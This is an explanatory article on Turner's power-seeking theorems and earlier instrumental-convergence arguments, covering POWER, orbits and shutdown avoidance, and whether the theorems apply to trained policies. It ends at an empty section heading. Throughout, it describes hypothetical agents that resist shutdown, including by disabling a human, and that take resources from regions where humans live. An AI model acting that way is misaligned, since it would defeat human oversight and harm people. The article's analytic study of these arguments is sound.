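# Power-Seeking Theorems and Whether They Apply to Trained AI Policies

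## The claim the theorems were meant to prove

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that act optimally for whatever goal they have. Alex Turner, who began the work as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proved the best-known ones with several co-authors between 2019 and 2022. Roughly, the theorems show that in many environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. Many readers took this as formal support for the instrumental convergence thesis, an older, informal claim about advanced AI. Turner later came to doubt that the theorems are very informative about the AI systems that companies actually train.

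### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea goes back to *The basic AI drives*, in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. These drives include self-improvement, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources.

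Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Nobody gives the robot a wish to survive, but it can't play chess when it is off. It therefore gives a very low score to any action that leads to being switched off, and a capable enough robot would act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter are also attractive because having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro thought this held whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, as long as it chose actions likely to achieve a goal.

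Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would become rational agents in the economic sense, which maximize the expected value of a utility function. This function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent whose choices fit no such function can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. He expected a self-improving system to find and remove such faults in itself.

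The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people do not normally have an urge to file their tax returns, even though filing averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans.

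That wording contains two claims. The first is that certain things are useful for most goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue those things. Bostrom connects the two by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals. This seems right for an agent that has a goal and reasons about how to reach it. It is much less clear what to conclude about a system that may not have a goal in that sense, and most of the later dispute is about such systems.

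Bostrom qualified the claim by saying that an agent without the technology to gather resources easily may not find it worth the effort, and that competition with agents of similar power complicates matters in ways nobody yet fully understood. But he thought a modest goal would do little to stop an agent from acquiring resources. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32.

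### The 2019 debate

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against this claim in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019). They said that intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and does not supply them, and that animals got their survival instincts from natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but the females do not seek dominance.

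LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and the argument that followed is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with a toy model in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. Russell argued that this behaviour emerged even though he had put no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct into the model.

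LeCun answered that he understood this but thought it relevant only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared safeguards to brakes, which manufacturers fit because cars without them would kill people. If a safeguard failed, he said, engineers could add new terms to the objective or build a second machine solely to stop the first. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had maximized clickthroughs and then stopped, which suggested to Russell that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that companies notice such mistakes and correct them.

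Zador objected differently, granting that killing the human might be a solution, but only an unnatural one, as X = 642 and Y = −638 is to X + Y = 4. He argued that humans might retaliate, and that a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter would have countless other ways to protect its off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal have measure close to zero, meaning they are a vanishing share of the possibilities. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not.

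Russell's example refutes the claim that self-protection requires a built-in instinct, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with other objectives and environments. Zador did make a claim about frequency, but he had no way to measure it. In his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complained that nobody in the thread realized they should be debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, or the probability that a system learns to seek it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the paper that presents the theorems, tries to answer the question about optimality. It opens with the disagreement between researchers who expect power-seeking and researchers who attribute that expectation to anthropomorphism, and offers mathematics to clarify it.

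### States, rewards and policies

Russell's coffee example and Turner's theorems use the same kind of model, a Markov decision process (MDP). In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, a *state* is everything on the screen at one moment: the maze, the remaining pellets, and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. An *action* is a push of the joystick. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next screen, given the current screen and the push. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on earlier screens. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every screen, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each screen.

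The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. An *optimal policy* for a given reward function and discount rate obtains the highest possible expected sum of discounted rewards.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction. If he goes left, he gets a reward of 1 on the next screen, then a ghost catches him and he gets 0 on every later screen. If he goes right, he gets 0 on the next three screens, 5 for a cherry on the fourth, and 0 after that. With discount factor γ, going left is worth γ and going right is worth 5γ⁴, so right is better when 5γ³ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.58. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is to go left, even though the ghost then catches him.

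Russell's example also depends on the discount rate. Suppose the button takes one turn to press, and the human would otherwise switch off the robot with probability p before the coffee arrives. Pressing multiplies the value of the coffee by γ and not pressing multiplies it by 1 − p, so pressing is strictly better only when γ is greater than 1 − p. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if the button takes no time to press or the agent does not discount.

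In Pac-Man, a reward function for eating pellets contains no term for survival. But being caught by a ghost ends the supply of pellets, so when the discount factor γ is near 1, an optimal policy generally avoids ghosts. The same would usually hold if the designer rewarded cherries, or time spent in the top left corner. If the designer instead gave the highest reward to the game-over screen, the optimal policy would steer into the nearest ghost. A theorem that optimal policies avoid ending the game therefore can't cover every reward function. It can only cover most of them, and since there are infinitely many, it needs a definition of "most".

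### Reward function, optimal policy, trained policy

A company that wants a neural network to play Pac-Man might train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. While the network plays, a program uses a reward function to compute the rewards and adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. When training ends, the network is a *trained policy*, which takes in a screen and outputs an action. It can run without anyone computing a reward.

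The optimal policy for the same reward function is defined by the MDP, the rewards and γ, whether or not anyone trains anything. It picks a best action even on screens that never came up in training. The trained policy can differ from it by playing badly, or by playing very well in training and going wrong later. If every training maze had its cherries in the corners, a network that heads for corners would earn the same rewards in training as one that heads for cherries, and the difference would show only in a maze with cherries elsewhere.

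A proof about optimal policies applies to trained policies only with a further premise about what training does. Participants in the 2019 thread came close to making this point. Russell said the worry applied to any system that operates by optimizing a fixed, known objective, which he said covered nearly all AI systems of the day. LeCun replied that developers train these systems in advance, that they "subsequently execute the task with no regards to the objective", and that almost none of them was autonomous. His point about autonomy concerned the technology of 2019, but his point about training is a more lasting problem for anyone who wants to apply the theorems, and nobody in the thread pursued it far. Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents and explicitly left the extension to learned, real-world policies to future work.

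### The first formal model

Before Turner, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, 2016) built a model in which they could derive the thesis. Both had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the paper on 26 November 2015 (*New paper*, 2015).

Their model divides the universe into n regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. It also holds a pool of resources, which it splits among the regions, and the actions open to it in a region depend on the resources it has put there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

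U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

which counts only the final state, and the agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest utility.

If the agent is indifferent to a region i, so that Uᵢ is constant, one might hope that it leaves the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it produces no new resources. They call a strategy within a region a *cheap lunch* if it preserves the resources that go into it and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

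Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than u. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. A strategy with only null actions there gets no resources from the region, so it earns at most u elsewhere. Region i contributes the same constant either way, so the strategy that uses the cheap lunch has higher total utility. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about region i. If Uᵢ, the utility from region i, can vary by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds as long as the strategy elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ.

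They illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which turns the cell into X for good, and it can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Utility is the number of 1s, with a weight for each region. A small instance shows the theorems at work:

- Region A reads 0 0 0 and has weight 1. Region H reads 1 0 1 and has weight 0.
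- If the agent leaves H alone, it can burn one cell of A to flip another, and it ends with a single 1. So u is 1.
- If it burns all three cells of H, it can flip all three cells of A and end with utility 3. Every optimal strategy does this.
- If H has a small positive weight w instead, at most 3w is at stake there. The theorem still guarantees that the agent takes resources from H whenever 3 > 1 + 3w, that is, for w below 2/3.

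Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a case in which humans live in region H. Putting more weight on H does not obviously help them, because the agent then arranges H to suit its own utility function, which need not resemble theirs. The model also provides a counterargument to the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Even if resources are plentiful elsewhere, the agent spares a region it does not care about only if taking the resources there would use more than it yields.

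"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" states that its theorems are not mathematically difficult and that its model "is not intended to be surprising". The agent is a literal maximizer, which is intractable in any realistic environment, and the paper acknowledges that the model cannot show when a bounded system would start to behave this way. The agent also stands outside its environment, so the model can represent self-preservation, half of what Omohundro was worried about, only through an ad hoc device such as a region state that removes all the agent's effective actions.

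Turner objected to how the model treats resources. An agent can always leave extra resources unused, so having more never hurts, and the modeler chooses what counts as a resource. It is therefore not very surprising that resources turn out to be useful for most goals. Turner wanted to assume less and start from a finite MDP with an arbitrary reward for each state and no regions, resource pool or additive utility. Any tendency to seek power would then have to come from the structure of the environment.

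### The order of the papers

Turner posted about the first version of his theorems on 5 December 2019, ten weeks after LeCun and Zador's article. The version of the paper that people now usually cite is from 2021, and the sequel on retargetable decision-makers is from 2022. Philosophers took up the subject later, among them Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and, in June 2025, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

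## The 2021 theorem about optimal policies

Turner and colleagues presented the final version of the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. It formally defines power and "most" goals, then gives conditions on an environment under which optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner usually explains the results with an example small enough to work through by hand.

The agent begins at *start* and can go to *candy* or *wait*. From *wait* it must go to *chocolate* or *hug*. *Candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are *terminal states*, meaning that the agent stays there forever once it arrives. A reward function can assign any number to each of the five states, and the results are about how often waiting is the optimal first move as those numbers vary.

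### POWER

Turner and colleagues base their measure of power on a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A reward function R represents a goal. The *optimal value* V\*(s, γ) of a state s is the highest expected sum of rewards, discounted at rate γ, that any policy can get from s, so it measures how well an agent in s can achieve that goal. Averaging the optimal value over many reward functions gives a first, rough measure of power.

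This plain average has two defects. First, it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even when the agent is stuck at candy and controls nothing. If every state gets a separate random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, an agent at candy gets 1/2 per step on average. Its average optimal value is then 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Second, the plain average includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect.

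The definition of POWER therefore subtracts the initial reward and rescales the rest:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D. After the subtraction, the rewards at the remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards and stays on the same scale whatever the discount rate.

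If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the largest of n draws is n/(n + 1) on average, which gives the values in the example.

- At candy, the agent gets the same random reward at every future step, so POWER is 1/2.
- At wait, it can pick the better of chocolate and hug, so POWER is 2/3.
- At start, POWER depends on γ. When γ is near 0, only the next state matters, and the agent picks the better of candy and wait, which gives 2/3. When γ is near 1, it picks the best of the three terminal states, which gives 3/4.

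An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER than going to candy. The definition compares two actions at one state and doesn't sort policies into power-seeking and harmless. An agent that waits and then takes the chocolate goes from a POWER of 2/3 to 1/2. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

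"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves that reversible moves change an agent's POWER very little when the discount rate γ is close to 1. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large losses of POWER at high discount rates therefore have to come from steps that are hard to undo, such as entering the candy state.

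An earlier measure of this general kind, *empowerment*, comes from information theory. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. Someone has to pick n, and the count can miss a real difference in control. Suppose an agent chooses one of two snacks now and does one of two activities later. In one world the snack determines the activity, and in another the agent can combine them freely. Both worlds have the same number of reachable states at each step, but only the agent in the second world can always get both its better snack and its better activity, so its POWER is higher. An appendix to the paper contains a pair of environments with this structure.

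POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal, which sometimes gives odd results. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give an example with an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the right side has a POWER of 3/4 and the left side only 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for that agent the right side offers a single outcome, worth 1/2 on average. In the appendix that contains this example, Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent actually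 knows how to find, but the main theorems use the version for ideal agents.

### Optimality probability

A state can offer a lot of power without being worth going to. To find out how often an action is worth taking, the paper defines the *optimality probability* of an action a at a state s. This is the probability that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes a at s:

P(s, a, γ) = the probability, for R drawn from D, that some optimal policy for R and γ takes a at s

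If two actions tie for best, both of them count as optimal.

In the example, going to candy gives R(candy) on every later step. Waiting gives R(wait) once and then the better of chocolate and hug forever. After rescaling, waiting is optimal when

(1 − γ) R(wait) + γ max{R(chocolate), R(hug)} ≥ R(candy).

With uniform rewards, the left-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that R(candy) falls below a given number in that range is just that number. So the probability that waiting is optimal is the average of the left-hand side:

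(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

It rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 0.5 and 2/3 in the limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer a state with further options to one without. A patient agent's return depends almost entirely on where it ends up, and two of the three possible final states are reached by choosing *wait*.

Waiting both seeks more POWER and is more often optimal here, but the two don't always go together. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, and a small change to the candy story produces the same numbers. Suppose candy is no longer terminal, so that an agent there can either stay or walk on to *wait*. For a patient agent, going to candy now seeks more POWER than going to wait (3/4 versus 2/3), because all three long-run outcomes are reachable from candy. But going to candy is optimal only when candy has the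 highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. When chocolate or hug has the highest reward, stopping at candy on the way is a detour. A theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power therefore can't follow from the definitions alone and needs a condition on the environment.

### The early version and its assumption about rewards

These figures all depend on D. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 at candy and 0 elsewhere, candy has a POWER of 1, wait has a POWER of 0, and going to candy is certain to be optimal. Anyone who doubts instrumental convergence can construct a distribution like this one.

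In early versions of the paper, Turner and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that rewards are *independent and identically distributed* (IID), meaning that each state's reward is a separate draw from the same distribution. Swapping the labels of two states then changes no probabilities, so candy, chocolate and hug are equally likely to have the highest reward. If ties have probability zero, there is a 2/3 probability that waiting is optimal for a patient agent, whatever the shape of the distribution.

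They applied the same reasoning to a grid world from Russell's textbook. The agent can stay put in any of 11 states, and the textbook's reward function makes it optimal to avoid one of them. Some other reward functions make it optimal to go there, but with IID rewards each of the 11 states is equally likely to be the best place to stay, so a patient agent does best to avoid that state for 10/11 of reward functions. If that state represents shutdown, and the agent will end up there unless it acts to prevent it, then prevention is also optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated prevention is.

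The theorem assumes that each state of the world gets a separately drawn random reward, but nobody chooses an AI system's goal that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that without this assumption they "could not prove much of interest", because a sufficiently tailored distribution can make any action likely to be optimal. They suspected that the conclusion would also hold for more plausible goals, such as cleaning a room, creating a vaccine or making coffee, none of which a deactivated agent can do. These examples are reasonable, but they were picked by hand, and the theorems of the time didn't cover them.

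### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

In the final version, Turner and colleagues no longer need the IID assumption, because they count rearrangements of a goal and ask in how many of them an action is optimal. Suppose the three terminal states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent cares only about its average reward per step in the long run. There are six possible orders:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first move |
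|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Go to candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Go to candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is the better choice in four of the six cases. This count is the same for any three distinct numbers, regardless of how far apart they are or where they came from.

A *permutation* of the states shuffles their labels. Applying it to a reward function moves the rewards to different states but leaves the list of numbers the same. The *orbit* of a reward function contains every reward function that permutations can produce from it. Strictly speaking, this also includes rearrangements that move the rewards of *start* and *wait*, so five distinct rewards give 120 arrangements. A patient agent's choice depends only on which terminal state has the highest reward, so waiting is optimal in 80 of them, again two thirds.

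"Most reward functions make action a better than action b" means that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make a strictly better as make b strictly better. Ties count for neither action. For example, terminal rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be arranged in three different ways. Waiting is strictly better when the 0 is on candy, and the other two arrangements are ties, so the count is one to zero and the orbit meets the condition. A reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit and produces a tie, which also meets the condition.

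Requiring a majority "in every orbit" is stronger than requiring a majority over all reward functions taken together. With only an overall majority, there could still be a family of goals in which most members make candy optimal, and a careful designer might hope to work within that family. The definition rules this out if a family means an orbit, but a designer could still pick exactly the right member of an orbit. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the count gives every member equal weight, although people may be much more likely to specify some members than others, a point critics have emphasized.

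Turner and colleagues state the definition for distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case. Suppose someone thinks candy has a 90% chance of being the most rewarding terminal state, and chocolate and hug have 5% each. Shuffling the labels gives three possible beliefs, with the 90% on candy, chocolate or hug. A patient agent is more likely to do best by going to candy under the first belief and by waiting under the other two.

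In symbols, let f and g be two quantities that depend on the distribution D, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions. Then f(D) ≥ₘₒₛₜ g(D) means that for every D,

#{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) > g(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) < g(D′)},

where # stands for the number of members.

The earlier results are a special case. If D is IID, shuffling the labels changes nothing, so D is the only member of its orbit. The inequality must hold for most of the orbit, so it must hold for D. In general, though, the theorem does not guarantee that the inequality holds for the particular distribution someone believes in. Turner and colleagues gave up that guarantee to cover every possible distribution. The person who puts 90% on candy learns that most rearrangements of their belief favour waiting, but they should still expect an optimal agent to take the candy.

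### The proof by swapping states

The proof pairs every reward function that makes candy optimal with another one that makes waiting optimal. For a patient agent in the example, it goes like this:

1. Take any reward function R for which going to candy is strictly optimal. R(candy) is then higher than both R(chocolate) and R(hug).
2. Exchange the rewards of candy and chocolate, and call the result R′. It belongs to the same orbit as R.
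3. Under R′, chocolate has the reward that candy used to have, and this is higher than the reward now at candy. So waiting is strictly optimal for R′.
4. Exchanging the rewards again gives back R. Two different reward functions therefore never turn into the same R′.

So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make waiting strictly optimal as make candy strictly optimal. The argument doesn't use the probability of R, so it doesn't need the IID assumption. Turner and colleagues also used permutations of this kind in their early proofs, but there they relied on the fact that a permutation leaves IID probabilities unchanged. Here they only need the permutation to match up members of an orbit.

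The argument doesn't work in reverse, because if a reward function is highest at hug, waiting is still optimal after candy and chocolate are exchanged. Exchanging candy with hug instead produces a different set of reward functions that make waiting optimal. Each reward function that makes candy optimal therefore has at least two counterparts that make waiting optimal, which is why the share is 4 out of 6. The 2021 paper's definition of "most" requires only one counterpart, so the theorems guarantee a share of at least half, ignoring ties.

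### Keeping options open at any discount rate

To apply the argument to other environments, Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do by adding up each policy's discounted visits to every state. A policy that goes from start to candy visits start once and candy γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) times. A policy that waits and takes the chocolate visits start once, wait γ times and chocolate γ²/(1 − γ) times. This list of numbers is the policy's *visit distribution*. The policy's value is the sum of each number times the reward of its state, so two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good for every goal.

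The visit distributions available after action A *contain a copy* of those available after action B if there is a way to swap pairs of states, leaving the rest unchanged, that turns every distribution available after B into one available after A. This is the formal version of saying that A gives the agent at least as many options as B.

Proposition 6.9 covers any discount rate. Suppose the visit distributions that are possible after taking action a at state s contain a copy of those that are possible after taking action b at s. Then for every γ from 0 to 1,

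P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, b, γ), and

E[POWER after a] ≥ₘₒₛₜ E[POWER after b].

For most distributions over reward functions, a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, and a seeks at least as much POWER as b. The proposition also has conditions on which states the agent can reach by which route. These rule out, for instance, a third action that leads into the same part of the environment and disrupts the comparison.

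The candy example doesn't satisfy the theorem's main condition. Going to candy produces one state with γ/(1 − γ) visits, while waiting for chocolate spreads the same total over two states, and no relabeling of states can turn one into the other. For some goals, the theorem's conclusion is false in this example. Take γ = 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Of the 120 ways to place them on the five states, going to candy is optimal in 66 and waiting in 54. Candy is optimal, for instance, when 1 is at *wait* and 0.99 is at candy, because an agent that waits would collect the 1 for a single step and then receive at most 0.5 per step.

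Proposition 6.9 applies if we add a state called *unwrap* that the agent has to pass through before it reaches candy. Both routes then take two steps, and exchanging *unwrap* with *wait* and candy with chocolate turns the only route through *unwrap* into one of the two routes through *wait*. Most reward functions therefore make going to *wait* at least as good as going to *unwrap* at every discount rate.

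This repair also shows how demanding the condition is. Every course of action on the smaller side needs an exact counterpart on the larger side, with the same timing and, where chance is involved, the same probabilities. One extra step breaks the match. The proposition covers a very wide range of goals and discount rates, but only in environments with a lot of symmetry.

### Larger sets of long-run outcomes

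The extra step at *wait* stops mattering if the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, as the agents in Theorem 6.13 do. Turner and colleagues describe where such an agent can end up by the long-run share of time it spends in each state, which they call a *recurrent state distribution*. It is the limit of a visit distribution multiplied by 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. In this limit, the contributions of *start* and *wait* shrink to zero, leaving three outcomes in which the agent spends all of its time at *candy*, all of it at *chocolate*, or all of it at *hug*. An agent that alternated between two states forever would spend half its time in each.

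Let A and B be two sets of long-run outcomes that are available from s. Suppose that A contains a copy of B. Suppose also that the states involved in A and B play no part in any other long-run outcome that is ever worth choosing, meaning one that is the unique best for some reward function. Then

P(A, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(B, average),

where P(A, average) is the probability that some outcome in A gives the highest possible average reward.

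In the candy example, A consists of chocolate and hug, and B consists of candy. Swapping candy and chocolate turns B into a part of A, and there are no other outcomes. So most reward functions make it optimal to end up at chocolate or hug, and therefore to wait. This result needs only the original version of the example, without *unwrap*.

"Larger" means that A contains a copy of B, and counting outcomes isn't always enough to establish this. Suppose an agent that chooses the candy must alternate forever between eating it and unwrapping the next piece. B still has one member, but that member now splits the agent's time between two states. Chocolate and hug each take up all of the agent's time, so no exchange of states turns B into a part of A, and the theorem doesn't apply.

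An agent may also need a discount rate very close to 1 before it behaves like one that maximizes average reward. If the reward is 0.99 at candy, 0 at *wait* and 1 at chocolate, waiting becomes optimal only when γ reaches 0.99. For any given reward function in a finite environment, some discount rate is close enough, but that rate depends on the rewards, and the theorem gives no single value that works for every reward function.

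### Why most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies Theorem 6.13 to a single place where the agent could remain forever. The paper's term for a state in which the agent can choose to stay is a *1-cycle*. Suppose that from s the agent can, with certainty, get to a 1-cycle x and settle there, and that it can do the same with at least one other 1-cycle, y. Then

P(every long-run outcome except x, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(x, average).

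The proof swaps the rewards of x and y. If staying at x is strictly best under some reward function, then staying at y is strictly best after the swap. The condition about other outcomes holds automatically, because x and "everything except x" together include every outcome.

This modest result applies to any single state, including ones unrelated to shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that idles in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that for most goals the robot should not idle there forever, but not that it should avoid the spot, since it can pass through and carry on.

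Shutdown is different when the model represents it as a terminal state, because an agent that enters it stays there. The agent can therefore end up elsewhere only by never entering shutdown. By the corollary, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, and so to avoid shutdown, provided that the agent maximizes average reward and has some other state in which it could settle.

The definition of "most" guarantees only that at least as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it. The share that favour avoiding it can be much higher. If the agent's only useful long-run outcomes are to stay in shutdown or in one of k other places, and each has a different reward, then shutdown has the highest reward in only 1 out of every k + 1 arrangements of those rewards. With ten alternatives that is 1 in 11, the same figure as in the textbook grid, but this calculation assumes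 nothing about how the rewards arose.

The paper also applies the corollary to Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost is immediately to his left and the rest of the maze is open on the right. Going left leads straight to a game-over screen, which Turner and colleagues treat as a terminal state that shows the final position. Going right keeps other final screens within reach. For most ways of assigning rewards to screens, avoiding immediate death therefore gives a higher average reward over time, even though hardly any of these reward functions resemble the game's own score. The corollary doesn't show that Pac-Man should survive indefinitely, because the highest reward may be on a game-over screen that he can only reach later.

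The argument about shutdown also covers cases in which avoiding it takes effort. Suppose a human is going to switch the agent off, and the agent can prevent this with certainty through a long series of steps. Those steps don't lower its average reward, because a finite delay doesn't change an average taken over an unlimited future. For Russell's coffee-fetching robot, pressing the button was worth the delay only if the robot was patient enough, and an agent that maximizes average reward always is. If shutdown isn't the best long-run outcome and the agent can reach a better one only by preventing shutdown, then an optimal policy includes preventing it.

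An agent might prevent shutdown by disabling a human, asking to be left on or leaving the room, depending on which actions the environment contains. The corollary doesn't distinguish between these. Turner and colleagues write that seeking control over an environment will often involve resisting shutdown and perhaps monopolizing resources. The part about resources is an extrapolation, since the corollary doesn't involve resources. They also caution that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Learned policies differ from optimal ones, and in many real-world tasks an agent can observe only part of the state it is in.

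## What the 2021 theorem leaves open

Several writers have cited the 2021 paper in support of claims about real AI systems. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists it among academic papers defending concerns about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Other philosophical work cites both it and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. In 2021, a commenter on one of Turner's posts pointed to an influential critic of AI safety arguments who seemed to think that an earlier version of the paper formalized the instrumental convergence thesis.

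Turner and colleagues caution against assuming that their results apply to learned policies or partly observable environments. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. They also write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves results about optimal policies in certain MDPs. Turner et al. expect the key conclusions to generalize, but anyone who cites the paper for what AI systems will do is relying on that expectation rather than on a proof.

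### Which environments the theorem covers

The same commenter told Turner that people should not cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument in AI alignment. The commenter counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and couldn't find a simple description of the environments the theorems cover, or an explanation of why those environments matter.

Turner replied that the advice had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He still agreed with it but thought it was no longer needed, because he believed he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most authors he could recall. He did accept that the paper needed a clearer account of when the theorems apply, and suggested that when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, the action with the "larger" set tends to be both optimal and POWER-seeking for an agent that maximizes average reward.

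Turner said that he could almost always apply the theorems to environments he wanted to reason about. His examples were Tic-Tac-Toe, Pac-Man, a small grid with a vase in it, and SafeLife, a game-like test environment that he admitted "requires a bit of squinting". These examples are some evidence that the conditions are not exotic, but they are simple environments picked by the theorem's author.

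The commenter's best counterexample was a version of Pac-Man in which one ghost moves at random. Dying immediately leads to one game-over screen with certainty. Because that screen shows where the ghosts are, any policy that survives the next move leads to a probability distribution over many screens. Relabeling the screens can't turn the certain outcome into such a distribution. The corollary about shutdown requires a second state that the agent can reach with certainty, and this game doesn't have one.

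Randomness can also make the conclusion false. In the candy example, suppose an agent at *wait* that tries for chocolate ends up at hug 10% of the time, and vice versa. Let the three terminal rewards be 1, 0.99 and 0, in some order. If candy has the 0.99, waiting is worth at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a patient agent takes the candy. It also does so if candy has the 1. Going to candy is therefore optimal in four of the six arrangements, up from two without the randomness. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 still favour waiting in four of the six, but "most" requires that no orbit favour the candy.

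Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave the case of "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work. Their conclusion about Pac-Man holds if the ghosts are predictable enough.

Turner and the commenter also disagreed about the vase. The paper suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The commenter observed that swapping the labels "intact" and "broken" turns every goal that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so most goals can't favour keeping it intact. Turner answered that he had only meant that most agents won't break it *immediately*. The commenter doubted this too. Even if Turner is right, agents that spare the vase at first to keep their options open could still break it later under half of all goals.

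### The weight given to each goal

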